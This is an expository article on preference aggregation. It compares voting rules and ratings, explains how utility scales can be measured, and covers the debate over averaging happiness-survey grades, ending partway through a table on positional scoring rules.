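# Ordinal and cardinal preference aggregation: turning rankings into scores, and what is lost

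## Rankings, ratings and the rules that combine them

Preference aggregation combines several people's preferences into one decision, or one ordering, for the group. Electorates do it when they choose a president, juries when they rank skaters or wines, and committees when they pick an applicant from a shortlist. Social choice theory, which draws on economics, philosophy and mathematics, studies the methods for doing this.

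Some methods ask people only to put the options in order. Others ask for numbers, which are also meant to show how much better one option is than the next. Supporters of numbers point out that a lukewarm majority and a passionate one can produce the same orderings. Critics doubt that a 7 from one person means the same as a 7 from another, or that voters will report their numbers honestly. Much of the dispute comes from loosely used terms, so it helps to define them first.

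### The basic terms

An *option* is something to choose or order, such as a candidate, a policy or a conference paper. A *voter* is anyone whose preferences go into the result, including judges and reviewers. A voter's *ranking* lists the options from best to worst without showing how far apart they are. A *rating* is a number that a voter gives to an option on a stated scale, such as 0 to 10. A *grade* is one of a small number of ordered categories, such as Excellent, Good and Poor. A *score* is a number that a rule or statistical model assigns to an option or to a place in a ranking. *Utility* is a number representing how good an option is for a voter, whether or not the voter reports it.

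*Ordinal* information uses only order, so it stays the same when the numbers are replaced by others in the same order. For example, utilities of 1, 0.9 and 0 carry the same ordinal information as 100, 3 and 2. *Cardinal* information also uses the relative sizes of the gaps. With 1, 0.9 and 0, the gap between the best and middle options is a ninth of the gap between the middle and worst. This ratio stays the same if the zero and unit change, as in converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, but not if the utilities are replaced by 100, 3 and 2.

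### One election under several rules

Take 100 voters and three options. Sixty voters rank A over B over C, and forty rank B over C over A.

Under *plurality*, each voter names one option and the option with the most votes wins. If everyone names their favourite, A wins by 60 to 40. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* describes plurality as the most widely used method, despite its many problems. Instant-runoff voting starts from rankings and repeatedly deletes the option with the fewest first places until one option has a majority of first places. A has a majority from the start, so it wins under this rule too.

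*Majority comparison* takes the options two at a time and counts how many voters rank each above the other. An option that beats every other one is the *Condorcet winner*. Here A beats both B and C by 60 to 40, and B beats C by 100 to 0, so A is the Condorcet winner. A Condorcet winner may not exist. Balinski and Laraki (2007), in *A theory of measuring, electing, and ranking*, reproduce an example of Condorcet's with 60 voters in which the majorities form a cycle, with X beating Y by 33 to 27, Y beating Z by 42 to 18, and Z beating X by 35 to 25.

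The *Borda count* turns each ranking into points that fall by equal steps from first place to last. With three options, first place earns 2 points, second place 1 and last place 0. A gets 2 points from each of 60 voters, for a total of 120. B gets 1 point from each of those 60 and 2 from each of the other 40, for a total of 140. C gets 40. B therefore wins, although a clear majority prefers A to B. The Borda count is one of the *positional scoring rules*, which give fixed points to each rank position and elect the option with the highest total. Plurality is another, with 1 point for first place and nothing for the rest.

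In the election of A, B and C, plurality and majority comparison happen to agree, but they need not. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives a case with 21 voters and four options, here called P, Q, R and S:

| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 3 | P, Q, R, S |
| 5 | P, R, Q, S |
| 7 | Q, S, R, P |
| 6 | R, Q, S, P |

P wins under plurality with 8 first places, though 13 of the 21 voters put P last. R is the Condorcet winner, but only narrowly, since R beats Q by 11 to 10. Q wins the Borda count with 44 points to R's 38, partly because every voter ranks Q above S. Theorists still disagree about whether Q or R should win. Condorcet thought Borda's method was decisively flawed because it could reject a Condorcet winner, and he built an 81-voter example in which it does. Borda's defenders answer that the size of each victory should count as well as the number of victories.

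Nothing so far depends on how strongly anyone feels. The following two sets of utilities both fit the rankings of the 100 voters. The 60 voters find B almost as good as A in the first set, the *mild majority*, and hardly better than C in the second, the *keen majority*.

| Utilities | Each of the 60 | Each of the 40 | Sum for A | Sum for B | Sum for C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild majority | A 1, B 0.9, C 0 | B 1, C 0.5, A 0 | 60 | 94 | 20 |
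| Keen majority | A 1, B 0.1, C 0 | B 1, C 0.9, A 0 | 60 | 46 | 36 |

The sum of all voters' utilities for an option is its *utilitarian welfare*. With the mild majority B has the larger sum, 94 to 60. With the keen majority A has it, 60 to 46. The tipping point is easy to find: B's sum is 40 plus 60 times whatever the majority voters think B is worth, so B comes out ahead whenever that figure is above one third. The rankings do not contain that figure. (Adding the columns also assumes that one unit of utility means the same for all 100 people. That is an *interpersonal comparison*, a statement that sets one person's utility against another's, and here it is simply part of the example.)

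Approval voting and score voting let voters express some of this difference on the ballot. Under *approval voting*, each voter marks every option as approved or not, and the option with the most approvals wins. Suppose voters approve whatever they value above 0.5. With the mild majority, all 100 voters approve B and only 60 approve A, so B wins. With the keen majority, A gets 60 approvals while B and C get 40 each, so A wins. But the 0.5 threshold is arbitrary, and a ranking does not determine where a voter draws the line. Suppose instead that all 60 majority voters approve A and the 40 others approve B but not A. B then overtakes A if at least 21 of the 60 also approve B.

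Under *score voting*, also called range voting, voters rate every option on a fixed scale and the highest total wins. If everybody honestly reports ten times their utility on a scale from 0 to 10, B wins by 940 to 600 when the majority is mild, and A wins by 600 to 460 when it is keen. Score voting therefore elects the option with the largest sum of utilities in both cases. The Borda count elects B in both because the rankings are the same.

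### How the two traditions met

Counting rankings and adding utilities have separate histories. The French mathematicians Jean-Charles de Borda and the Marquis de Condorcet founded the formal study of voting in the 1780s, although Balinski and Laraki trace a refinement of Condorcet's method to Ramon Lull in 1299 and Borda's method to Nicolaus Cusanus in 1433. Jeremy Bentham, a contemporary of Borda and Condorcet, wanted to judge the interest of society by the sum of its members' utilities, as he wrote in 1789. According to the economist Amartya Sen's *The Possibility of Social Choice* (1999), welfare economics followed Bentham until the 1930s, when Lionel Robbins and others persuaded economists that comparing people's utilities had no scientific basis. "Every mind is inscrutable to every other mind," Robbins wrote in 1938. Economists then tried to judge social welfare from individual orderings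 alone, which left them with much the same information that Borda and Condorcet had used. Abram Bergson and Paul Samuelson explored what further criterion such judgments would need. Kenneth Arrow's 1951 book gave the problem its modern form and proved that no rule working from rankings can meet a short list of mild-looking conditions.

### Three things called cardinal

"Cardinal" became a label for a whole side in this argument, and writers now use it to describe at least three different things. Preferences are cardinal if the gaps between a voter's utilities are meaningful. A ballot is cardinal if voters can report those gaps and not only the order. A rule is cardinal if its result depends on the sizes of the numbers and not only on which is larger. Any of these can be cardinal while another is not.

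Ballots differ from preferences most obviously when voters misreport, but they can also differ when voters are honest. Balinski and Laraki point out that a judge may dislike a wine and still give it a high grade for its merits. Lehtinen (2015), in *A welfarist critique of social choice theory*, argues that Arrow confuses ballots with preferences in one of his examples. Arrow imagined three people whose utilities run from 1 for their best option to 0 for their worst. Two hold A 1, B 0.9 and C 0, and the third holds B 1, A 0.5 and C 0. B has the larger sum, 2.8 to 2.5. If C, which everyone likes least, is removed and each person's utilities are rescaled to run from 1 to 0 again, A wins by 2 to 1. Arrow took this as a reason to reject summing utilities scaled in this way. Lehtinen replies that if utility means something substantial, such as the satisfaction of a desire, then removing C changes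 only what people can report, not how they feel about A and B.

The mild majority shows the same effect on a larger scale. If C withdraws and the voters stretch their ratings to fill the scale from 0 to 10, the 60 now give A 10 and B 0, and B's lead of 940 to 600 becomes a defeat by 600 to 400. Measured by how strongly the voters actually feel, B is still ahead by 94 to 60. Hillinger (2005), in *The Case for Utilitarian Voting*, answered Arrow's example by saying that voters could rate each option on an independent scale and leave B's rating unchanged. They could, but Hillinger also grants that voters facing only two options have a strong incentive to use the whole scale. Strength of feeling can also affect elections whose ballots collect only rankings. Lehtinen cites models of strategic voting in which it changes the outcome of such elections, because how much voters care affects whether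 they vote for something other than their favourite.

The Borda count converts ordinal ballots into points. An option's total equals the number of votes it gets across all its head-to-head contests. B gets 40 votes against A and 100 against C, which makes 140, while A gets 60 against each rival, which makes 120. B's 20-point lead means that voters placed B above a rival 20 more times than they placed A above one. The points look cardinal, but the equal steps between them come from the rule, and no voter has stated that the gap between first and second place equals the gap between second and third.

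In *majority judgment*, the method that Balinski and Laraki propose, each voter gives every option a grade in words. The rule then finds each option's median grade, which is the middle one when its grades are ordered from best to worst, or the lower of the two middle ones if the number of voters is even. The option with the highest median wins. If two options tie, the rule removes one median grade from each and compares again. *Majority Judgment vs. Majority Rule* (Balinski and Laraki, 2017) describes a jury of six at Université Paris-Dauphine that used the method to rank applicants for doctoral fellowships. One applicant received two grades of Excellent, two of Very Good, one Good and one Passable, which gave a median of Very Good.

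This ballot contains more than a ranking, since a voter who puts B second can call B Very Good or Poor. The median, however, uses only the order of the grades. An example from the Stanford Encyclopedia, with five voters and grades from 0 to 4, makes this easy to check:

| Option | Grades from the five voters | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 4, 4, 2, 2, 1 | 2.6 | 2 |
| Y | 3, 3, 0, 3, 0 | 1.8 | 3 |
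| Z | 1, 2, 3, 4, 2 | 2.4 | 2 |

X wins under score voting, Y wins under majority judgment, and Z is the Condorcet winner. Replacing every 3 with 9 and every 4 with 10 keeps all the grades in the same order, but it raises Y's mean to 5.4 and X's only to 5.0, so the score-voting winner changes from X to Y. Y still has the highest median. The choice of numbers for the grades can therefore decide an election under score voting, but it makes no difference under majority judgment.

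Balinski and Laraki wrote in 2007 that their theory is neither "cardinal", because adding grades is meaningless, nor "ordinal", because a voter's message depends on the particular words of the scale. Ten years later they called the grades an ordinal scale of measurement. These descriptions are consistent if the 2007 remark about words concerns the ballot, while the remark about adding grades and the later description concern the arithmetic. The method relies on voters sharing a language, so that Very Good means roughly the same to all of them. A graded ballot also does not guarantee that the option with the largest sum of utilities wins. If the 60 voters of the mild majority grade A Excellent and B Very Good, and the other 40 grade B Excellent and A Poor, then A's median is Excellent and B's is Very Good, so A wins even though it has 60 units of utility and B has 94.

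### Are all voting methods cardinal?

The economist Claude Hillinger argues that the contrast between ordinal and cardinal voting methods is mistaken, because practically every method is already cardinal. *Utilitarian Collective Choice and Voting* (Hillinger 2004) excepts only the unanimity rule. However voters mark their ballots, he argues, the count converts the marks into numbers and, with rare exceptions, adds them. The 2005 paper concludes that Arrow's theorem does not apply to voting, because the theorem is about procedures that turn orderings into an ordering, while real voting procedures turn numbers into numbers. Hillinger attributes the familiar defects of elections to needless limits on what voters may express.

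This description of the arithmetic is mostly right, though majority judgment, published a few years later, takes medians instead of sums. The conclusion about Arrow does not follow. Given the rankings of the 60 and the 40, the Borda count returns B whether the majority's preference is mild or strong. Its result depends only on the rankings, so Arrow's theorem, which is about functions of rankings, covers it even though it adds up scores. Hillinger comes close to admitting this, writing in *On the Possibility of Democracy and Rational Collective Choice* (2004) that the Borda count is the method closest to an ordinal scale, and allowing in the 2005 paper that there is no logical reason against applying ordinal conditions to cardinal procedures.

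Hillinger's complaint about restricted ballots is much stronger. Plurality uses a scale of 0 and 1 but lets each voter use the 1 only once, which he compares to measuring a pile of sticks while allowing only one of them to be longer than a metre. Without this restriction, plurality becomes approval voting. With five options, and leaving out votes that treat all options alike, a voter can cast 5 different votes under plurality, 30 under approval voting and 240 on the scale of 1, 0 and −1 that he prefers. Classing every method as cardinal would hide these differences in what voters can report.

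A freer ballot does not by itself ensure that the winner is the option with the largest sum of utilities. To reach that conclusion, Hillinger must also assume, as he openly states, that the scores can be read as the voters' cardinal utilities. No way of counting votes can establish this, because it depends on what a voter's 9 out of 10 reflects.

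## When one person's ranking can be given a numerical scale

The order in a voter's ratings is easy to check by offering the voter choices between pairs of options. The gaps are harder, because a choice between two options shows only which one the voter prefers. Measurement theory, the study of when numbers can stand for qualities such as length, loudness or preference, gives conditions under which the gaps mean something for a single person. (Whether one person's unit matches another's is a separate problem.)

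### What an order alone provides

Numbers can represent a ranking only if it is complete and transitive. Complete means the person can compare any two options, even if they judge them equally good. Transitive means if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C. If there are finitely many options, these two conditions are also sufficient. One way to assign the numbers is to count how many options each one is at least as good as, including itself. If A is ranked above B and B above C, the numbers are 3, 2 and 1. Better options always get larger numbers under this method.

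These numbers are only ordinal, so any strictly increasing transformation of them represents the ranking equally well. Caldini (2023) points out in *On the notion of measurable utility* that the difference between two of these utilities does not measure how much better one option is than the other. Marginal utility, the extra utility from a little more of something, also has no meaning here, although economists relied on it for generations.

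Counting doesn't work when there are infinitely many options, such as all possible sums of money. If the options can still be put in a numbered list, each can be scored by adding 1/2 if it is at least as good as the first option on the list, 1/4 if it is at least as good as the second, and so on. A continuous range has too many options to list. For such ranges, the economist Gérard Debreu proved a theorem in 1954, building on work by Samuel Eilenberg. It applies when the set of options forms a single connected piece and some listable collection of options comes arbitrarily close to all the others. On such a set, a complete and transitive ranking has a continuous numerical representation exactly when the ranking itself is continuous. A ranking is continuous if, whenever x is strictly better than y, any small enough change to x leaves it better, and likewise for worse.

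Lexicographic preferences, which work like the order of words in a dictionary, fail this test. Imagine a patient who judges treatments by the chance of survival and by comfort, each on a continuous scale from 0 to 1, and who uses comfort only to break ties. The ranking is complete and transitive, but no numbers can represent it. If some did, then for every chance of survival, the most comfortable treatment would get a higher number than the least comfortable, with an interval between them. The intervals for different chances of survival could not overlap, and each would contain at least one fraction. There would then be a different fraction for every point between 0 and 1, which is impossible, because fractions can be put in a numbered list and the points between 0 and 1 cannot. The patient's ranking is not continuous, since the smallest loss in survival outweighs any gain in comfort. If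 the list of treatments were finite, numbers could represent the same patient's ranking.

### Fixing the scale with lotteries

To give the gaps meaning, the person has to supply more than a ranking of the options. In 1944, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern asked for a ranking of lotteries over the options. *Utilitarian Theorems and Equivalence of Utility Theories* (Hosoya 2023) gives a modern statement of their theorem. The ranking of lotteries must be complete and transitive, and it must also satisfy independence and continuity. Independence requires that if lottery P is better than lottery Q, then P mixed with any third lottery is better than Q mixed with that lottery in the same proportion. Continuity requires that if P is better than Q and Q is better than R, some mixture of P and R is exactly as good as Q. A person whose ranking meets these conditions ranks lotteries by their expected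 utility, for some utility function over the options. That function is unique except for its zero and its unit.

We can find the numbers by asking one question per option. We set A at 1 and C at 0, then offer the voter a choice between B for certain and a ticket that gives A with probability p and C otherwise. If the voter is indifferent when p is 0.9, then B's utility is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. A voter in the mild majority of the earlier election would answer this way. A voter in the keen majority, whose utility for B is 0.1, would choose the ticket whenever p is above 0.1.

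Not everyone meets the conditions. Someone who finds C so dreadful that they would accept no chance of it, however small, violates continuity. People violate independence more often, as in a pair of choices that the French economist Maurice Allais described in 1953. Many people prefer $1 million for certain to a gamble with a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. They also prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. The first choice differs from the second only by adding an 89% chance of $1 million to both options, so these preferences violate independence, and no von Neumann-Morgenstern utility function can represent them.

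### Fixing the scale with differences

A more direct method is to ask people to compare the gaps themselves. The Norwegian economist Ragnar Frisch suggested in 1926 that people can rank changes as well as options, for instance by saying whether moving from B to A is a bigger improvement than moving from C to B. Few economists noticed, since Frisch wrote in French for a Norwegian mathematics journal. According to Caldini's history, Oskar Lange showed in the 1930s that if a differentiable utility function fits such a ranking of changes, any other function that fits it differs only in its zero or unit. Franz Alt worked out in 1936 the conditions under which a fitting function exists. Patrick Suppes and Muriel Winet produced their own set of 11 axioms in 1955, probably without knowing of Alt's result, which was published in German.

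Lloyd Shapley's 1975 version, which both Caldini and Hosoya generalize, needs only three conditions once the ranking of changes is complete and transitive. First, the ranking of changes must match the ranking of options, so that changing from z to x is at least as good as changing from z to y exactly when x is at least as good as y. Second, if the change from y to x equals the change from w to z, then the change from z to x must equal the change from w to y. (With numbers, x − y = z − w implies x − z = y − w.) The third condition is again continuity.

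On a continuous range of options, these comparisons fix the scale by repeated halving. Suppose £0 has utility 0 and £100 has utility 1. If going from £0 to £30 is exactly as much of an improvement as going from £30 to £100, then £30 has utility 0.5. Halving each of these intervals in the same way gives the sums with utility 0.25 and 0.75, and continuing the process gives every sum a number.

A ballot with three candidates has no such midpoints. The voter can only say whether B lies closer to A or to C. With A at 1 and C at 0, "closer to A" places B above 0.5, and only an exact tie between the two gaps would fix its value. A bound can still be enough to show which option has the larger sum of utilities. In the election with 60 and 40 voters, B had the larger sum whenever the 60 valued it above one third. If all 60 say that B is closer to A, B therefore has the larger sum. If they say it is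 closer to C, B could lie anywhere from 0 to 0.5, and either option could have the larger sum. More options narrow the bounds. Suppose a voter ranks four options and finds the step from the second to the first larger than either of the other two steps, but smaller than those two combined. The top step then covers between a third and a half of the scale, so the second option lies between 0.5 and 0.67.

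Critics have long objected that nobody can observe the comparisons this approach needs, whereas lotteries involve choices that someone could actually offer. Caldini accepts that it is still unclear whether anyone can observe and reproduce a person's ranking of differences.

### Fixing the scale with trade-offs

When options have several attributes, ordinary choices can reveal the gaps in value between them, without lotteries or direct comparisons of differences. Suppose a tenant choosing between flats says that 50 square metres at £900 a month is exactly as good as 40 square metres at £800, and that 50 square metres at £980 is exactly as good as 40 square metres at £900. The rent increases from £800 to £900 and from £900 to £980 each cancel the same gain in space, so they count as equal steps for this tenant, even though one is £100 and the other £80. Asking the same question at other rents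 divides the whole rent scale into equal steps, and a fixed step in rent can be used to divide the size scale in the same way.

In 1964 Duncan Luce, a mathematical psychologist, and John Tukey, a statistician, gave conditions under which the value of a flat is a number for its size plus a number for its rent. They called this conjoint measurement. The tenant's preference between two rents must not depend on the size of the flat, nor the preference between two sizes on the rent. Trade-offs must also chain together: if going from 40 to 50 square metres is worth one rise in rent, and going from 50 to 60 is worth a further rise, then going from 40 to 60 must be worth both. Size and rent must vary finely enough that a change in one can be exactly offset by a change in the other, and enough small steps must eventually cover any difference. The two resulting scales share a unit, and each has its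 own arbitrary zero. Debreu had already treated continuous attributes in 1960. If at least three of them matter, and preferences over any group of them never depend on the rest, values can be added in this way without a separate condition on chaining.

These conditions fail when attributes interact, as when a garage is worth more to someone who has a car. Even when they hold, the scale is unique only among scales that add a score for each attribute. Someone could instead multiply transformed scores for size and rent and get the same ranking of flats, with different gaps between them. Equal steps on the scale are steps that trade off equally, and reading them as equal amounts of satisfaction requires a further assumption. Lottery utilities have the same limit, because they are unique only among scales that rank lotteries by averaging.

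### Does a lottery measure strength of preference?

Suppose a person is indifferent between £25 for certain and a coin toss for £100 or nothing. With £100 at 1 and nothing at 0, the lottery method puts £25 at 0.5. The first £25 may bring as much satisfaction as the next £75, or each pound may bring the same satisfaction and the person may simply dislike gambling. The person would answer the lottery questions the same way in either case. For this reason, Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa objected in 1957 to reading lottery utilities as strengths of preference, with an argument by the economist John Harsanyi in mind. The difference could affect a vote. A cautious voter for whom B lies exactly halfway between A and C might give up B only for a 70% chance of A and C otherwise. A utility of 0.7 would then overstate how much that voter likes B.

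Hosoya replies with a theorem that applies to groups and to one person who weighs several criteria, such as someone choosing dinner by taste, salt and sugar. Hosoya assumes that two lotteries equally good on every criterion are equally good overall, that two improvements equal on every criterion are equal overall, and that any combination of levels is conceivable. It follows that the overall utilities are weighted sums of the utilities for each criterion, and that on every criterion the lottery scale and the difference scale must be the same except for their zero and unit.

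The proof uses the same reasoning as the example of the flats. Suppose that on one criterion the lottery utility of an amount is its square root, while the difference utility is the amount itself. Going from 0 to 1, from 1 to 4 or from 4 to 9 adds 1 to the square root, so the same gain on another criterion offsets each of these steps. The person has only one ranking of dinners without lotteries, so that gain must also offset each step on the difference scale. But the steps measure 1, 3 and 5 on that scale, which is a contradiction because the same gain cannot offset steps of different sizes.

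Hosoya accepts that the assumption about lotteries is very strong for a society, because it prevents the society from being more cautious than its members. The problem seems to remain when the criteria belong to one person, although Hosoya thinks it disappears. Suppose one restaurant serves dinners that are either both delicious and healthy or neither, with equal chances, and another serves dinners that are either delicious or healthy but never both, again with equal chances. Both restaurants offer a 50% chance of a delicious dinner and a 50% chance of a healthy one, so the assumption makes them equally good overall. Yet a cautious diner may reasonably prefer the second, which never serves a dinner that is neither delicious nor healthy. Anyone who finds that preference sensible still has reason to keep the two scales separate.

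### When an average of grades means something

Surveys and juries usually skip all this. They collect grades, number them 1, 2, 3 and compare averages. If the grades carry only an order, an average can be trusted only when every increasing relabelling leads to the same comparison. Three invented towns show when this happens:

| Town | Grade 1 | Grade 2 | Grade 3 | Mean with 1, 2, 3 | Mean with 1, 2, 5 | Mean with 1, 4, 5 |
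|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ash | 10% | 80% | 10% | 2.0 | 2.2 | 3.8 |
| Birch | 40% | 30% | 30% | 1.9 | 2.5 | 3.1 |
| Cedar | 30% | 30% | 40% | 2.1 | 2.9 | 3.5 |

Ash is ahead of Birch with the usual labels but behind it when the top grade counts as 5. Cedar is ahead of Ash with both of those labellings but behind it when the middle grade counts as 4. Only Cedar and Birch keep the same order throughout.

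A town's mean equals the value of grade 1, plus the gap from grade 1 to grade 2 times the share of people with at least grade 2, plus the gap from grade 2 to grade 3 times the share with grade 3. Relabelling the grades changes the gaps but not the shares. Ash has 90% at grade 2 or above against Birch's 60%, but only 10% at grade 3 against Birch's 30%. Ash's lead over Birch is therefore 0.3 times the lower gap minus 0.2 times the upper gap, which is negative when the upper gap is more than one and a half times the lower. Cedar's share is 10 percentage points higher than Birch's at both cut-offs, so no choice of gaps can reverse their order.

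The same argument works for any number of grades. If one group's share at or above each grade is at least as large as another's, and larger for some grade, the first group has the higher mean under every relabelling. Statisticians call this condition first-order stochastic dominance. If each group leads at some cut-off, either can have the higher mean if the gap between labels at its cut-off is made large enough. The order of two means therefore stays the same under every relabelling exactly when one distribution dominates the other. Medians avoid this problem, and *Robust Ranking of Happiness Outcomes* (2019) proposes them for this kind of data, but they can be uninformative, as they are here, where all three towns have a median of 2.

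### The dispute over happiness surveys

Happiness research is the largest test of these ideas, because it averages answers such as "very happy", "pretty happy" and "not too happy". Hammond, Liberini and Proto (2013), in *Do Happier Britons Have More Income*, applied stochastic dominance to British survey data. Bond and Lang (2019), in *The sad truth about happiness scales*, argued that dominance among the reported grades is not enough, because each grade covers a range of feelings and people who give the same answer may differ a great deal. With three grades and no assumption about how feelings are spread within them, group 1 is certain to be happier on average than group 2 only if nobody in group 1 chooses the lowest grade, nobody in group 2 chooses the highest, and the share of group 1 in the top grade is at least the share of group 2 in the middle one. Cedar and Birch fail this test, as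 nearly any two real groups would. In the empirical appendix, Bond and Lang (2018) examined nine well-known findings and found no case that passed.

Researchers usually fill the gap by assuming that happiness follows a normal distribution, or bell curve. An example from an earlier draft, Bond and Lang (2016), shows that this can leave open which group is happier on average. In one group 20% are very happy, 60% pretty happy and 20% not too happy. In the other the figures are 28%, 53% and 19%, so the second group dominates in the reported grades. Fitting bell curves, with the cut-offs between grades at 0 and 1, gives means of 0.50 and 0.60 and standard deviations of 0.59 and 0.68. Because the second group is more spread out, the curves imply that it has more very miserable people as well as more very happy ones. Stretching the bottom of the scale and compressing the top far enough then gives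 the first group the higher mean. By Bond and Lang's formula, the stretch needed here makes happiness slightly less skewed than US incomes, and in the opposite direction.

They did the same with real findings. The Easterlin paradox is that richer people within a country report more happiness, but the country's average happiness hardly rises as it grows richer. In US data from 1973 to 2006, if happiness is assumed to follow a bell curve, its average falls slightly as national income rises, and its spread also falls. Moderately stretching the lower end of the happiness scale makes the relation between national income and average happiness positive, but a much stronger stretch is needed to make it statistically significant.

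Bond and Lang are right that the answers alone cannot rule out such stretches, but their opponents question whether all stretches are equally believable. Kaiser and Oswald (2022), in *The scientific value of numerical measures of human feelings*, used British, German and Australian records covering about 700,000 people to test whether satisfaction ratings predict what people do a year later. People who gave lower ratings to their home, relationship, job or health were more likely to move, separate, change jobs or go to hospital. In 9 of 12 comparisons, a single rating predicted these events better than a set of social and economic variables, though often by a small margin. The relation was also close to a straight line, with some curvature, so equal steps in the rating went with roughly equal changes in the chance of these events. This is good evidence that the ratings carry information.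 It is weaker evidence that equal steps in the rating reflect equal steps in happiness, because the chance of these events need not rise in equal steps with unhappiness. Bond and Lang had already made a similar point about test scores, which predict wages even though they are only ordinal.

Liu and Netzer (2023), in *Happy Times*, looked for the missing information in how long people take to answer. Someone far above the line between "unhappy" and "happy" should choose "happy" faster than someone just above it. They surveyed about 8,000 people online, asked each to refine their first answer, and found that those who then took the more extreme position had answered the first question faster. The difference was significant at the 1% level in 25 of 28 comparisons. Response times can therefore show how feelings are spread among people who gave the same answer. With two possible answers, one group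 is happier if at every moment a larger share of it has already answered "happy" and a smaller share "unhappy". With this test, Liu and Netzer could rank group averages with high confidence in every comparison of risk attitudes and of satisfaction with work and social life. For overall happiness, the test worked only for some pairs of groups. With three possible answers it never worked, because a person in the middle category who moves away from one cut-off moves closer to the other.

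*Measuring the Unmeasurable* (Kaiser and Lepinteur, 2025; revised June 2026) provides the most extensive evidence. It measures how uneven a labelling is by dividing the standard deviation of the gaps between consecutive labels by the largest standard deviation possible. Equal gaps score 0, and a scale on which one gap covers the whole range scores 1. For the invented towns, relabelling 1, 2, 3 as 1, 2, 5 scores 0.5. The mildest relabelling that brings Birch level with Ash is 1, 2, 3.5, which scores 0.2.

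They then asked 1,127 people in Britain and the United States to place the numbers 0 to 10 of a life-satisfaction question along a line, spaced as they had understood them when answering. The average unevenness was about 0.17. About 36% of the people who passed the checks said they had meant the spacing to be equal, and very few had an unevenness above 0.5. Other methods, including one that compared people's ratings of their own height and weight with the true figures, mostly gave averages between 0.12 and 0.17. On this evidence, changing the scores from 1, 2, 3 to 1, 2, 5 is far-fetched, but a reversal at 0.2 requires only slightly more unevenness than the average respondent reported. The slider task derives from Alt's idea and has the same weakness, because it relies on people's own reports of the size of the gaps.

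Kaiser and Lepinteur next recalculated 28,522 estimates from 73 published papers on wellbeing. About 60% of the estimates could change sign under some relabelling, but only about 25% could if the relabelling had to be no more uneven than people's average use of the scale. Among the estimates behind the papers' conclusions, those significant at the 5% level almost never changed sign under such mild relabellings. This weakens the most pessimistic reading of Bond and Lang, at least for scales with more than three grades. The relative sizes of effects were much less robust. The spacing of the grades rarely changed whether unemployment lowered satisfaction or whether income raised it, but the estimated income needed to make up for a lost job varied widely even under mild relabellings.

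## Giving points to rank positions

A ranking has no grades to convert into numbers, so the most common way to score it is to give fixed points for each place and add up each candidate's points. Formula One gives 25 points for first place, 18 for second and 15 for third, while the Eurovision Song Contest gives 12, 10 and 8. Someone has to choose the gaps between the points, just as with the labels on a happiness scale, and the choice can decide the winner. In the election where 60 voters rank A over B over C and 40 rank B over C over A, A beats B by 2,100 to 2,080 with Formula One's points for the top three places, but loses by 1,040 to 1,080 with Eurovision's.

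Adding the same number to the points for every place, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, never changes the winner. We can therefore describe any positional scoring rule for three options as 1 point for first place, s for second and 0 for last, with s between 0 and 1. Plurality has s = 0 and the Borda count has s = 1/2. At s = 1, the option with the fewest last places wins, a rule called *antiplurality*. The points for the top three places give s = 0.3 in Formula One and s = 0.5 in Eurovision. In the example, A gets 60 points and B gets 40 + 60s, so B wins only if s is above 1/3. C gets 40s points and never wins.

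### Why add up points at all?

Instead of giving points to rank positions, a group could eliminate options one at a time or compare them in pairs. But H. Peyton Young proved in 1975 that, among rules for choosing winners from rankings, only positional scoring rules meet four conditions. *Optimal social choice functions* (Boutilier, Caragiannis and colleagues, 2015) restates these conditions, and three of them are anonymity, neutrality and continuity. Anonymity means that who cast which ballot makes no difference. Neutrality means that if two options swap names on every ballot, they also swap places in the result. Continuity means that if a group elects A alone, enough copies of that group will outweigh any fixed set of other voters.

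The fourth condition is *reinforcement*, which Young called consistency. Suppose two groups vote separately and at least one option wins in both. If the groups then pool their ballots, the winners must be exactly the options that won in both.

Instant-runoff voting fails this test. Imagine two districts with 13 voters each:

| Ranking | District 1 | District 2 | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 4 | 4 | 8 |
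| B, A, C | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| C, A, B | 6 | 3 | 9 |

In District 1, B is eliminated first and A beats C by 7 to 6. In District 2, C is eliminated first and A beats B by 7 to 6. When the districts pool their ballots, A has the fewest first places and is eliminated first, and B beats C by 17 to 9. This cannot happen with points. Each option's pooled total is the sum of its district totals, so an option with the highest total in both districts must also have the highest pooled total.

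The theorem relies mainly on reinforcement, a condition people can reject. Every rule that always elects a Condorcet winner violates reinforcement for some pair of groups, so anyone who insists on electing Condorcet winners must give it up. Without continuity, the other conditions still lead to points, but the rule may then use a second set of points to break ties left by the first. John Smith had proved a similar theorem in 1973 for rules that rank all the options. Roger Myerson showed in 1995 that axioms of this kind lead to adding up points even when the ballots are not rankings, as in approval voting and score voting.

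None of these results determines what the points should be. Plurality, the Borda count and antiplurality all satisfy Young's conditions.

### The best points for each place

One way to choose the points is to maximize average utilitarian welfare. Apesteguia, Ballester and Ferrer (2011), in *On the Justice of Decision Rules*, assume that each voter's utility for each option is an independent draw from one known distribution, and that a unit of utility means the same for every voter. If a voter ranks an option second of three, the best estimate of its utility to that voter is the average value of the second-largest of three draws. We estimate the option's utilitarian welfare by adding these averages across voters. This is a positional scoring rule in which the points for place k are the expected utility of a voter's k-th best option. No other rule that uses only the rankings has higher expected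 welfare.

Boutilier and colleagues reach the same result from weaker assumptions. Each voter's whole set of utilities must come independently from the same distribution, and that distribution must be symmetric across options, but one voter's utilities for different options may be correlated. Their proof uses the fact that when two electorates merge, an option's expected welfare is the sum of its expected welfare in each. The best rule therefore satisfies reinforcement, so by Young's theorem it must be a scoring rule.

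The calculation is easy for a uniform distribution, in which every utility between 0 and 1 is equally likely. With three options, the three random utilities cut the interval from 0 to 1 into four pieces that are equally long on average, so the expected utilities are 3/4, 1/2 and 1/4. Rescaling these so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1 gives points of 1, 1/2 and 0, which is the Borda count. The same argument gives equal steps for any number of options.

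Under an exponential distribution, high utilities are rarer than low ones. If the mean is 1, the lowest of three draws averages 1/3, the middle one averages 1/2 more than the lowest, and the top one averages 1 more than the middle. The expected utilities are 11/6, 5/6 and 2/6, which rescale to points of 1, 1/3 and 0.

The table applies these points to the 60 and 40 voters. It also includes a distribution whose density rises steadily from 0 to 1, and a Pareto distribution with exponent 2, which produces very high utilities more often than the exponential does.

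| Assumed distribution | Expected utility of best, middle and worst | Points | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
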